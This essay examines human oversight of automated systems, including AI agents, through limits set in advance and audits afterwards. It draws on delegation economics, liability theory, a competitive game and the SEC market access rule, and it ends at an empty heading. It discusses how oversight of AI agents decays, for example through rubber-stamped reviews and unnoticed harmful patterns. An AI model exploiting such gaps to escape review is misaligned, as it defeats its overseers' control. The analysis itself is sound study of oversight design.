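# Human oversight by limits set in advance and audit afterwards

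## Replacing approval with limits and audit

Human oversight of an automated system means checking what the system does and keeping the power to change it. Its simplest form is approval, in which the system proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it. Approval works badly for systems that act very fast or very often, such as trading programs that send orders in fractions of a second, or AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, without approval of each step). The people responsible for such systems can instead set limits in advance, let the system act by itself within them, and audit the record afterwards. Securities firms, process plants and AI developers all use some version of this arrangement.

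Much of the vocabulary for human oversight of automated systems comes from debates about weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as a robot that selects targets and uses force only on a human command, and a human-on-the-loop weapon as one that does so under the supervision of an operator who can override it. The report counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the operator made no practical difference. In general use, a human *in the loop* approves each action before it happens, while a human *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene.

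People can also oversee a system mainly before and after it acts. An *ex ante limit* is a bound on what the system may do. People set it in advance, and a mechanism enforces it without asking them again. An *ex post audit* is a review of what the system did, based on its records. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, treat this as a distinct mode of oversight and trace it to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. As automation speeds up, monitoring and intervening get harder, so supervisors do more of their useful work by planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Their running example is an AI secretary that sorts mail, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Its owner could approve every item, but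 then the secretary would be of little use to her.

A weakness of the loop terms, as DiNapoli (2026) points out in *The End of the Loop*, is that a person's position depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Likewise, a manager who caps a trading program's orders fully decides how much to risk but has no part in thousands of other decisions. DiNapoli would drop the terms, but they do little harm as labels for *when* a person acts, provided nobody takes them as a measure of how much control the person has.

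### What approval costs

*Decision latency* is the time between the moment when a system could act and the moment when it does. Approval adds to it. A simple model in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which deals with AI agents in regulated finance, shows how much. Let L be the automated processing time, W the wait for human review, and p the share of cases that go straight through. The mean time per case is then

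p × L + (1 − p) × (L + W) = L + (1 − p) × W.

The model has no measured values, but invented ones show how it behaves. If processing takes one second, review takes an hour and one case in a hundred goes to a person, the mean time per case is 37 seconds, 36 of which are spent waiting for review. Doubling the speed of the machine saves half a second. Halving the share of cases that people review saves 18 seconds, so a firm that wants faster decisions has a strong reason to reduce human review.

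A wait for approval matters more when everything around it moves faster. On the New York Stock Exchange, the average execution time for small orders at the going price fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). If a trader had taken five seconds to approve such an order, the total time would have increased by about half in 2005. In 2009, the approval would have taken about seven times as long as the execution.

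Much automated work is not under such time pressure. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66% of the deployed agents it surveyed could take minutes or longer to respond, and that 15 of the 20 systems it studied in depth could run in the background while people did something else. A five-minute check makes almost no difference to an agent that processes requests overnight.

Checking every decision takes too much time when there are thousands of them. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) compare the rate G at which a system produces decisions that need approval with the rate H at which a person can properly verify them. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to verify each change to a program can verify 48 in an eight-hour day. At 480 a day, she has one minute for each and will start to rely on a proxy, such as whether the automated tests passed. The records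 show the same signature whether or not she verified the change. Romanchuk and Bondar expect the shift from verification to proxies to occur at a sharp threshold somewhere above G = H, but they support this with an argument and no measurements.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the general drift, from a software company studied from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of merged code changes, and they reached that target about ten months later. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against the assumption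 that less thorough review must quickly cause damage. The lost scrutiny may have been worth little, or reversals may reflect only the faults that somebody has found, and data from one company are not enough to settle the question.

Competition makes it harder for firms to keep waiting for approval. A firm that waits loses business immediately and visibly, while the harm that waiting prevents is uncertain and may fall on others. Each firm can therefore gain by dropping the check, even where all of them would prefer that everybody kept it. In the release adopting its market access rule, the SEC (2010) described brokers who let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, which could cut delays and helped the brokers compete for volume. The SEC understood that some of these brokers applied no checks before the orders arrived. Soldiers reason similarly about adversaries.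 DiNapoli quotes an American general who told a Senate committee in 2020 that people should move from in the loop to on the loop, so that decisions could come at "the speed of relevance". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that a bottleneck at the human reviewer gives organisations a reason to show the reviewer less.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. It recommends reserving human decisions for defined points, which deployers choose based on an action's risk and whether it can be reversed.

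### How harm grows until somebody notices

Once nobody approves each action, a faulty system carries on until somebody finds out. *Detection delay* is the time between the start of a harmful action and the moment somebody notices it. If the system acts at a rate r, each action does harm h, and the detection delay is D, then roughly

harm before the stop = r × h × D,

unless a limit caps the total first. With a cap C on cumulative harm, the result is whichever is smaller, r × h × D or C.

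The SEC's 2010 release includes an example of a malfunctioning high-speed trading program. Such programs could by then place more than 1,000 orders a second. If one kept repeating an order for 300 shares at $20, worth $6,000, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. If all of them were purchases and the firm had to resell the shares at prices 1% lower, it would lose $7.2 million.

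The program places $6 million of orders a second, so even a supervisor who notices the problem in one minute instead of two faces $360 million of orders. A $10 million cap on total orders would halt the program in under two seconds, without anyone watching.

However, the cap has to be the right kind. Each order in the example is ordinary, and a limit of $1 million per order would have let all 120,000 through. Only a check that totals orders over time or detects repetition catches the fault. The SEC accordingly asked brokers for controls that reject orders of unreasonable price or size, both individually and over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

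The formula treats noticing and stopping as simultaneous, but the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* lists network lag, slow human thinking and missing information among the things that delay a remote supervisor. Anyone testing a handover from machine to person would do better to follow *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) and record separately the time until the person acknowledges the alarm, the time until they have competent control, and what the system did in between. The formula also assumes that every action does the same harm, but in a falling market later orders may do more damage than earlier ones.

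More seriously, it assumes that somebody can count the harm. Baum and colleagues imagine that their AI secretary declines meetings for a week, each time for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The owner would object if she saw the pattern, but she can't see it in any single refusal, and she had not thought to set a limit on it. Here r is small, h is close to zero, and D lasts until she reads a week's refusals together.

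### Preventing, stopping and learning

People use "oversight" to mean preventing harm, stopping harm once it has begun, and learning from it afterwards. A tool that does one of these well may be useless for another.

A limit prevents harms that the person who set it foresaw and could define in terms a machine can measure. A cumulative limit can also stop a program that has used up its allowance, even when no supervisor is watching. People don't learn much from limits alone, although a log of refused actions shows where the system repeatedly hits them.

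A *kill switch* immediately stops one system or one firm's activity. It does nothing until a person or an automatic alarm has detected the trouble, and it can't undo what has already happened. If an operator had thrown the switch two minutes into the SEC's example, he would have prevented every later order but none of the $720 million. *Rollback*, which restores a system to an earlier state, can repair some damage of this kind. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that both tools may fail when an agent takes consequential, irreversible steps.

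An audit examines what has already happened, so its value depends on what people change as a result. Baum and colleagues therefore describe oversight as a repeated cycle in which the owner writes down her instructions, lets the agent run, inspects what it did and revises the instructions. Inspecting the secretary's week would reveal a commitment to students that the owner held but had never put into words. This cycle can easily fail. No person can inspect a million machine-written justifications, and a correction is wasted if it reaches the agent only after the next round of work. Faults also continue between reviews. One that starts at a random moment between weekly reviews runs for three and a half days on average before the next review, and longer if the reviewer misses it.

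Most serious regimes combine limits with audit. Under the SEC's rule, brokers set credit or capital thresholds that orders must meet before entering the market. Surveillance staff receive reports of executed trades immediately, and the firm reviews these controls at least once a year. The rule does not require a person to approve each order.

### Whether the person still has control

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, would regard limits and audit as insufficient for AI agents. Limits would fall short because developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of action, or all their failures, in advance. Audit would also fall short because reviewing finished outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, though this objection is weaker when the auditor has a full log of the agent's steps and not only its final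 product. They conclude that people must judge an agent's actions as it takes them.

Mitchell and colleagues weaken their case for live supervision with their own account of how it decays. Users who face a stream of permission requests stop reading them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-run problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more the machine does, the less practised its operator is when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including deliberate pauses in the interface, staff rotation and training to preserve skill. Their main disagreement with the advocates of limits is over whether such support can keep human attention good enough at the speed of the machine. So far they have proposed a programme for doing this but have not shown that it works.

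The two approaches can work together. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Limits can help provide that time by reducing the number of decisions that reach a person. Baum and colleagues also want the instructions to name conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. How to set those conditions remains open. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that too many requests lead people to approve them mechanically, but if there are too few, a request may come only after an irreversible step.

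Baum and colleagues draw on a philosophical account of control that can apply even to someone who approves nothing. The account, called meaningful human control, sets two conditions. The first is *tracking*: the system's behaviour would be different if the relevant human reasons were different. The second is *tracing*: at least one person in the chain of design and operation understands what the system can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. A manager who halves a cap and sees the program's trading fall by half has some control in the tracking sense, but it may be limited. A trading program can stay under every cap while it builds up a risk that its owners would never have accepted, just as a self-driving car can brake, merge and yield correctly without responding to its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

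Limits and audits may also produce only the appearance of control, with documents that satisfy a regulator but change nothing. Baum and colleagues accept this objection. They claim that their conditions make the pretence easier to spot but do not prevent it, and they conclude that a high-risk system that cannot meet the conditions should not be deployed yet.

Whether a person who only sets limits and reads records still controls the system depends partly on how control is defined. It also depends on facts that differ from case to case: whether the limits were set on a measure of the harm that actually occurred, who could loosen them when they began to cost money, and whether anyone who read the records then changed anything.

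## The economics of delegating within limits

In a standard economic model, a *principal* sets limits and lets an *agent*, usually a human, make decisions on her behalf within them. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the model to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis, which described a tension between letting the agent choose from many options and stopping it from pursuing its own aims too far. The principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well, so she can only choose which decisions to allow. This restriction suits trading programs, because bonuses don't motivate a program. A program's owners can try to rewrite it to bring its aims closer to theirs, and the model then applies to whatever difference remains.

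According to *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), Holmström proved that a best set of permitted decisions exists but did not work out what it looks like. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) solved the case in which all circumstances are equally likely, and Alonso and Matouschek extended the solution to other distributions.

### The best cap

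Suppose a trader chooses the size of a position, a, for the manager of a trading desk. The manager's ideal size is s, which depends on market conditions that only the trader sees. The manager considers all values of s from 0 to 1 equally likely. The trader wants s + b, where b is a constant *bias* towards larger positions. The manager's loss is (a − s)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The trader's loss is (a − s − b)².

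With no limit, the trader always picks s + b and the manager always loses b². If she sets a cap c, he picks s + b when the cap allows it and c when it does not. For caps between b and 1, her expected loss is

L(c) = b² × (c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3.

The first term covers the states in which the trader gets what he wants, and the second covers those in which the cap stops him. The derivative of the loss with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. For b below 1/2, the best cap is therefore 1 − b, which leaves an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3. At b = 1/2, the trader hits the cap in every state, so the position is always 0.5. For larger biases, the manager still does best to fix the position at 0.5.

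With b = 0.2, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Manager's expected loss |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.040 |
| Cap at 1.0 | 0.035 |
| Cap at 0.8 (the best cap) | 0.029 |
| Cap at 0.6 | 0.040 |
| Position fixed at 0.5 | 0.083 |

A cap at 1.0 forbids only positions that the manager would never want, yet it achieves half the possible gain. A cap at 0.6 is no better than no cap. In this example, a limit that is somewhat too loose is therefore safer than one that is too tight by the same amount.

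Even the best cap leaves most of the loss in place. In 60% of cases the trader stays below the cap and still overshoots by 0.2, and these cases account for 0.024 of the remaining loss of 0.029. The cap prevents extreme positions but does not correct the routine bias below it, which the manager could find only by reviewing many decisions together.

The manager will also come under pressure to raise the cap. The trader hits it whenever s is above 0.6. If s is between 0.6 and 0.8, the cap still allows him a larger position than she wants, but if s is above 0.8, both of them would prefer a larger position than the cap allows. So when he complains that the limit is too tight, he is right half the time. She can't tell when he is right, because he would make the same complaint in either case. If she gives way every time, her loss returns to 0.040.

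The manager may also face the opposite temptation, to overrule the trader when he stays below the cap. If he picks 0.5, she can infer that s is 0.3 and cut the position. But a trader who expects this will stop choosing sizes that reveal s. Alonso and Matouschek show that the arrangement works only if the manager has enough to lose from breaking her word. If she has too little, the best she can do is offer a short menu of permitted sizes. A device that enforces the limits without her involvement may help with both temptations, provided that its settings are not too easy to change.

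A cap is not always the best limit. Let F(s) be the probability that the right position is no larger than s, and f(s) the corresponding density. Alonso and Matouschek prove that a cap is best if F(s) + b × f(s) rises throughout the range, and that a fixed decision is best if it falls throughout. The sum rises when all positions are equally likely to be right. It can fall when small positions are nearly always right, and freedom then mostly gives the trader chances to take too large a position.

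### When approval is worth the wait

Suppose a person can check every decision, learn s exactly and set the position to s, but waiting for the check causes a loss of d. This is then the manager's only loss, since there is no error. With b = 0.2, approval beats the best cap only while d is below 0.029. Comparing approval with having no limits at all would put the threshold at 0.040, and so wrongly favour approval when d is between 0.029 and 0.040. The correct threshold rises with the bias, reaching 0.083 at b = 1/2, so a longer wait is worthwhile when the agent's aims are further from the manager's.

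Approval is unlikely to be perfect, because a reviewer often knows less than the agent and can only accept a proposal or reject it in favour of some default. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) cites Mylovanov's 2008 result that the best veto arrangement is equivalent to the best delegation arrangement if the principal also chooses the default. A reviewer with no information of her own may therefore add delay without improving on a well-chosen limit.

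The threshold of 0.029 also assumes that the manager must approve everything or nothing. Alonso and Matouschek mention firms in which division managers decide on investments up to a certain size and their superiors decide on larger ones. Suppose d is 0.03 and the trader may take positions up to 0.17 without asking but must refer anything larger to the manager. If the trader doesn't mind waiting, the manager's expected loss is about 0.027, slightly less than under either the best cap or approval of every decision.

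### Unknown bias and more than one decision

The formula 1 − b is useful only to a manager who knows b. If she believes b is 0.2 and sets the cap at 0.8, but b is actually 0.4, she loses 0.088, slightly more than if she had ignored the trader and fixed the position at 0.5. If b is −0.2, the trader is too cautious, so the cap never binds and she needs a floor instead.

*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) finds that a principal who does not know how biased an agent is should set a single cap for all agents, if her losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error. She then does not need to offer different limits and learn about agents from which they choose. This holds whatever the distribution of biases, but she still needs some idea of how biased agents tend to be in order to choose the level of the cap.

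The principal may also not know how likely each state is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. It proves that for a bias b of up to 1/2, no fixed set of limits can bring this loss below b², the loss under full delegation, but drawing the limits at random can. In the paper's example with b = 1/2, the principal fixes the decision at 1/4 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.1875, because the two rules do badly in different states. The paper's best rule also works if the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias. But the benefit is small for modest biases. At b = 0.2, the paper's formula gives a reduction from 0.0400 to 0.0393, which hardly seems worth the trouble of unpredictable limits. The results for randomised caps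 in *Random Cap* (2026) depend on a constant bias. If the bias varies with the state, the principal may need to randomise the lower bound as well as the upper.

*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that when an agent makes several decisions, the principal can do better by linking them than by capping each one separately. In some cases it is best to fix the *sum* of two decisions and let the agent choose how to divide it. Suppose that a trader manages two unrelated positions and wants each to be 0.4 larger than his manager does. Under the best separate caps, the manager's total loss is 0.149. If she instead fixes the sum at 1, he can't inflate both, and since he is equally biased towards each, he splits the total just as she would want. Her loss is then 0.083. With a bias of 0.2, separate caps are better, with a loss of 0.059 against the same 0.083.

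All of this assumes that the principal can place every action on a scale and measure it. The owner of the AI secretary could have capped how many meetings it declined per week, but only after realising that these refusals were the problem. For an open-ended task, deciding what to measure may be harder than deciding how high to set the cap, and the delegation model offers little help with choosing the measure.

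### Rules beforehand and liability afterwards

So far the principal has borne the whole loss. When a firm's activity can harm outsiders, the state can set safety rules beforehand or make the firm pay afterwards through liability. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1984, gives four conditions that determine which is better. Rules are more attractive if

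- the regulator knows at least as much about the risk as the firm does;
- the firm could cause more harm than it can pay for;
- the firm might escape being sued, for example because the harm is widely spread or hard to trace;
- the rules are cheap to administer.

Liability has a basic advantage on the last of these, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator must check compliance all the time.

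Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses the second and third conditions in a formula. A firm that could cause harm h, has assets y and faces a lawsuit with probability q expects to pay q × min(h, y) if an accident happens. If the harm is $100,000, the firm's assets are $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%, the firm expects to pay $30,000, and it will take only as much care as if the harm were that small. A safety rule avoids this problem, but a regulator who can't observe each firm's risk has to set one standard for all firms, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.

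Shavell gives an example in which firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best single rule requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this rule if firms have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and 65%, but worse if they have $60,000 and 50%. In the first two cases, using both is better still, with the rule relaxed to $70 and $76 respectively, because the threat of liability leads the riskier firms to do more than the rule requires. In the third case, liability is too weak to add anything, so the best rule is still $86.12.

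Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue for combining liability with regulation even when firms can pay in full and are sure to be sued. Under negligence law, a firm pays only if a court finds that it took too little care, and the firm doesn't know in advance how much care the court will require. If it is only slightly unsure, it takes extra care to be safe, and may take too much. If it is very unsure, a little more care barely changes its chance of being found liable, so it takes too little. A minimum standard increases care in both cases, so it helps when firms would take too little care and does damage when they would already take too much. Where a standard helps, it should be set below the ideal level of care, since liability will lead firms to take more care than the standard requires.

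Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that this argument needs a mild additional premise, which they supplied. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives a further reason to combine rules with liability when money cannot fully compensate the victims, as with death or serious injury.

For automated systems, these arguments support imposing an outer limit that most careful firms would meet anyway, and holding firms liable for harm that occurs within it. How strict the limit should be depends on how much of that harm firms would actually pay for. Liability is a poor safeguard when a small trading firm or AI developer could cause losses many times its own capital.

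### When rivals gain by dropping limits

A firm may also loosen its limits because its competitors have loosened theirs. *Firm-chosen limits* are those that a firm sets and can change on its own, while *collectively imposed limits* bind all rivals through law or a common rule. A simple game with two firms shows why the difference matters. The payoffs are invented, and the first number in each cell is firm A's.

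| | Firm B keeps limits | Firm B drops limits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps limits | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| Firm A drops limits | 13, 6 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps its limits, A earns 13 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its limits, A earns 7 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping them. A earns more by dropping its limits in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both drop their limits and earn 7 each, although both would prefer the 10 they would each earn if both kept them. This can happen even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the risks.

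A regulator could impose a penalty on any firm that drops its limits. If the penalty is above 3, a firm that drops its limits while its rival keeps them earns less than 10, so each firm does best to keep them whatever its rival does. Neither firm then pays the penalty, and both earn more than they would without it. If the penalty is between 1 and 3, one firm is likely to pay it and take the business, while the other complies and loses business. At 2, for example, a firm whose rival has limits still gains by dropping its own (11 against 10), while a firm whose rival has none does better to keep them (6 against 5). If audits catch only some violations, the expected penalty has to exceed 3, so the fine itself must be larger.

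The SEC's decision to stop brokers from letting customers' orders through unchecked is a real example of replacing firm-chosen limits with imposed ones.

The game depends on three assumptions, each of which may fail. The first is that limits slow a firm down or lose it business. If a firm without limits could earn only 9 against a rival that keeps them, two firms that both kept their limits would have no reason to drop them, even without a regulator. Many limits may carry no such disadvantage, especially where work is not urgent.

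The second assumption is that firms cannot verify each other's limits. If they can verify them, and they compete repeatedly, each can threaten to drop its own limits permanently as soon as the other does. Dropping its limits first then gains a firm 3 once and loses it 3 in every later round, so a firm will keep its limits if it values all the later rounds together more than the current one. The threat does not deter a rival that can loosen its limits in secret.

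Third, others have to bear part of the cost of accidents, so Shavell's analysis of liability is relevant here. Suppose that dropping limits causes an average of 5 in harm to outsiders, which the payoffs above leave out. If a firm expects to pay only half of this, or 2.5, it will still drop its limits against a rival that keeps them. If it expects to pay all 5, it will keep its limits even without a specific rule. When the firms pay for little of the harm, an agreement between them is not enough to protect outsiders either, because both may profit from agreeing on limits that are too loose.

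A firm will therefore keep limits voluntarily if they mainly prevent losses it would bear itself, or if customers and lenders can verify them and will pay for the added safety. It may also keep them if it expects rivals to notice and retaliate when it drops them. Trading firms are probably fairly careful with limits that protect their own capital, although a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may not be. Firms are more likely to abandon voluntary limits that mainly protect other people, particularly when a competitor is gaining business without them.

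## The SEC Market Access Rule

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers to run automatic checks, called *pre-trade controls*, on every order from their own traders or customers before it reaches a US exchange or similar trading venue. Before the rule, brokers followed a mixture of exchange rules, official advice and their own habits, and many orders reached exchanges unchecked.

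### Naked access

Only registered brokers can be members of a US exchange, so everybody else has to trade through a broker. As trading became automated, brokers began letting hedge funds and other large customers send orders electronically under the broker's *market participant identifier*, the code an exchange uses to identify which member an order comes from. The broker remained legally responsible for all trading under its code.

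In *direct market access*, the customer's orders passed through the broker's systems on the way to the exchange. In *sponsored access*, they bypassed those systems, although an outside technology firm might still check them. If nobody checked them, the customer had *unfiltered* or *naked* access. The broker then might not know what its customer was trading and could not control it. Some brokers accepted the customer's assurance that it had suitable checks of its own.

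Customers wanted sponsored access partly because it helped them keep their strategies confidential and saved them money. For example, exchanges charge lower fees to members with high volumes, so several small firms could trade under one broker's code and earn a discount that none could get alone. They could have pooled their volume with checks in place, but customers who went without checks did so for speed. By 2010 the fastest systems responded to orders in under a millisecond, and any check used up some of that time.

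The research firm Aite Group estimated that naked access accounted for 38% of average daily volume in US shares, according to press reports the SEC cited. In a letter to the SEC, Lime Brokerage gave a range of 10% to 38% and added that the share of orders placed was probably much higher. Some fast trading strategies execute only a small percentage of their orders, so volume figures understate how many unchecked orders were placed.

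Some brokers refused to offer naked access because they considered it too risky. The SEC feared that without a rule, competition would force them to offer it, much as in the two-firm game above. The SEC (2010) proposed the rule in January of that year, explaining that the New York Stock Exchange and the brokers' self-regulatory body had mostly given advice. Nasdaq had written a binding rule, but later postponed it until almost a year after its approval. The rule covered only orders sent to Nasdaq, so even then a customer who found the checks too slow could have traded elsewhere.

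The proposal also described several accidents. In 2009 Southwest Securities, a US broker, announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but Southwest had no effective means of stopping the orders in time, and the trading went on until the end of the day.

In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen but instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. Exchange rules did not allow Mizuho to cancel the trade. A person had entered the order, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the error. A limit on the value of orders would not have helped, because the intended and mistaken orders both had a nominal value of 610,000 yen. The SEC pointed out that a control comparing order prices with the market price would have stopped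 the mistaken order.

### The parts of the rule

The first part of the rule limits the broker's financial exposure. The broker sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and its system must reject any order that would take the total over the threshold. Where appropriate, it also sets narrower limits, such as on one industry or one security. The SEC expects the broker to research each customer's business, finances and trading patterns before choosing a threshold, to document the decision, and to adjust the threshold when circumstances change.

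The system must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is outside appropriate limits or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders. It can check orders one by one or over a short period. The SEC gives the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. As with Mizuho, the intended order and the mistaken one have the same value, so a credit threshold cannot separate them.

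Duplicate orders are harder to define than wrong prices. An individual investor who sends the same order ten times in a second has almost certainly made a mistake, but a high-frequency trader may have intended to. Brokers told the SEC that a strict test would reject legitimate orders, and the SEC agreed that the test could be more tolerant for high-frequency traders than for individual investors. The check is therefore likely to be loosest for the customers whose faulty programs could do the most damage in a minute.

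A second group of controls covers legal compliance. The system must block orders that break pre-trade rules, such as orders in a security that an exchange has halted or that the customer may not trade. It must also deny access to people and accounts that the broker has not authorised. Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades but do not have to investigate possible fraud or manipulation at once. The reports also show the broker how much its customers have actually bought and sold, which the pre-trade checks can only estimate.

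The rule also requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker may adjust them, including during the trading day. The SEC reasoned that customers who ran the checks on their own orders would in effect be policing themselves. A broker can buy its software from an exchange or another independent firm, but it can't rely on software that the customer or the customer's affiliates control. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, objected that customers' technology could be just as good. It also feared that brokers' controls would slow customers down and so give the brokers' own trading desks an advantage. The SEC kept the restriction, but customers can add stricter checks of their own.

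The broker may hand over some duties to a customer that is itself a registered broker. For instance, the two can agree in writing that the customer will watch for insider trading in an investor's account, since it deals directly with the investor and may be better placed to spot it. *A Return to Modesty*, a summary of the rule by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that this exception does not extend to the financial controls. The broker that provides the access remains responsible in all cases.

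Several firms wanted the exchanges, rather than brokers, to run some of the checks, because an exchange could apply the same test to every order it received. An exchange could catch a wrong price this way, but it can't add up a customer's trading on other exchanges. The SEC left the duty with brokers and allowed them to use exchanges' tools as part of their systems.

Finally, the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has carried out its yearly review. Critics said that this was burdensome and that few chief executives understand computerised risk controls. The SEC replied that specialists would do most of the work and that senior management should answer for the result. The certificate identifies who is responsible for the system, but the SEC estimated that certification would take five hours of the chief executive's time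 each year, which is little time to understand the system.

### One order through the checks

Suppose a hedge fund with a credit threshold of $1 million sends its broker an order to buy 2,000 shares at $20, worth $40,000. The rule does not prescribe a sequence of checks or any numbers, so the ones here are invented. The broker's system might do the following:

1. It confirms that the order comes from an authorised account.
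2. It checks that the exchange has not halted trading in the share and that the fund may trade it.
3. It compares the price with the current market quote and the size with a maximum. If the quote is $20.05 and the system allows a difference of 5%, a price of $20 passes and a price of $200 fails.
4. It counts how many identical orders the fund has sent in the last second.
5. It adds the order to the fund's existing exposure and compares the total with $1 million.

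If the order fails any step, the system rejects it. Otherwise, the system sends it to the exchange. People made their decisions earlier, when they chose the 5%, the maximum size and the $1 million.

The fifth step is difficult because the broker has to decide what counts as exposure. Suppose the fund has bought $600,000 of shares and has open orders, not yet executed, for another $900,000. Goldman Sachs suggested counting only executed trades, which would leave the fund $400,000 below its limit. The SEC rejected this approach because a fast program can enter far too many orders before the broker learns which have executed. But if the broker counts every open order in full, the new order takes the fund to $1.54 million, and the system rejects it even though most of the open orders may never execute.

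The SEC compromised by letting brokers discount open orders according to a reasonable model of how likely they are to execute. If the model puts the likelihood at 20%, the fund's exposure is

$600,000 + 0.2 × $940,000 = $788,000,

and the order passes. If all the open orders then execute, the fund will hold $1.54 million of shares, 54% more than its threshold. This is most likely when prices suddenly fall, because sellers then accept many standing offers to buy at once. The discount is therefore least reliable when the broker most needs the limit to hold. The SEC told brokers to keep checking their models for accuracy and suggested early warnings when a customer approaches its threshold.

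A broker can also divide the threshold among exchanges. In the SEC's example, a customer with a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 on each. The broker then doesn't need to keep a running total across all five, but it can't transfer unused allowance from one exchange to another. The customer therefore can't buy $300,000 of shares on a single exchange, even if it has no other orders.

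### What the checks cost, and whom they hurt

The SEC estimated that the rule would cost 1,375 brokers about $114 million initially and $113 million each year after that, or roughly $83,000 and $82,000 per firm. The initial figure came from an illustrative scenario in which 69 firms built a risk system from scratch, at about $303,000 each, and the other 1,306 upgraded theirs, at about $72,000 each.

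Brokers thought these numbers were far too low. One put the cost of technology alone at $500,000 to $1 million a year, and another at more than $2 million. The SEC answered that firms with such high costs would be "significantly outnumbered" by firms with minimal ones. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the estimate was right. If only the 69 firms without a system each had to pay $2 million a year, they would spend $138 million in total, more than the estimate for the whole industry.

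The SEC put no dollar figure on the benefits. The rule would have to prevent about 18 losses the size of Southwest's $6.3 million loss every year to cover its estimated running costs. Brokers also have reason to prevent such losses without a rule. The better argument for the rule is that one firm's error can spread to others. In September 2008 erroneous orders from a single firm drove Google's share price down by as much as 93% and forced Nasdaq to cancel numerous trades. The SEC also pointed to 6 May 2010, when US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes before recovering, as evidence of how quickly a price shock could move through them.

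The dispute over speed was sharper. Small firms argued that naked access let them compete with large ones, since they couldn't afford their own direct connections to exchanges. One commenter said the delay from passing orders through a broker's risk system would put some small trading firms out of business by making their algorithms useless.

The SEC did not give a figure for the delay, but it conceded that the rule would slow orders down, could restrict the algorithmic trading of some small firms, and might lead small brokers to merge, leaving customers with less choice and higher costs. It considered these harms justified by the protection the rule gave the market. It also replied that all brokers would have to stop offering naked access, so none could keep the speed advantage it gave.

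This reply deals with only part of the complaint. A firm does lose less by accepting a check when its rivals must accept one too. Wedbush Securities, a broker, had asked for certain filters on all orders, arguing that firms would be more willing to use them if they did not affect relative speed. But the small firms were also worried about rivals with their own exchange connections, and the same duty can slow one firm more than another. Those rivals must now check their orders too, but they can do so on systems they designed for their own trading, while a small customer has to use somebody else's.

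Some commenters expected trading firms to register as brokers to avoid this extra step, while others expected small brokers to close. The SEC thought the two effects might cancel out over time. The number of brokers might then stay about the same, but both effects would favour firms that can afford their own connections.

### Thresholds that each firm chooses

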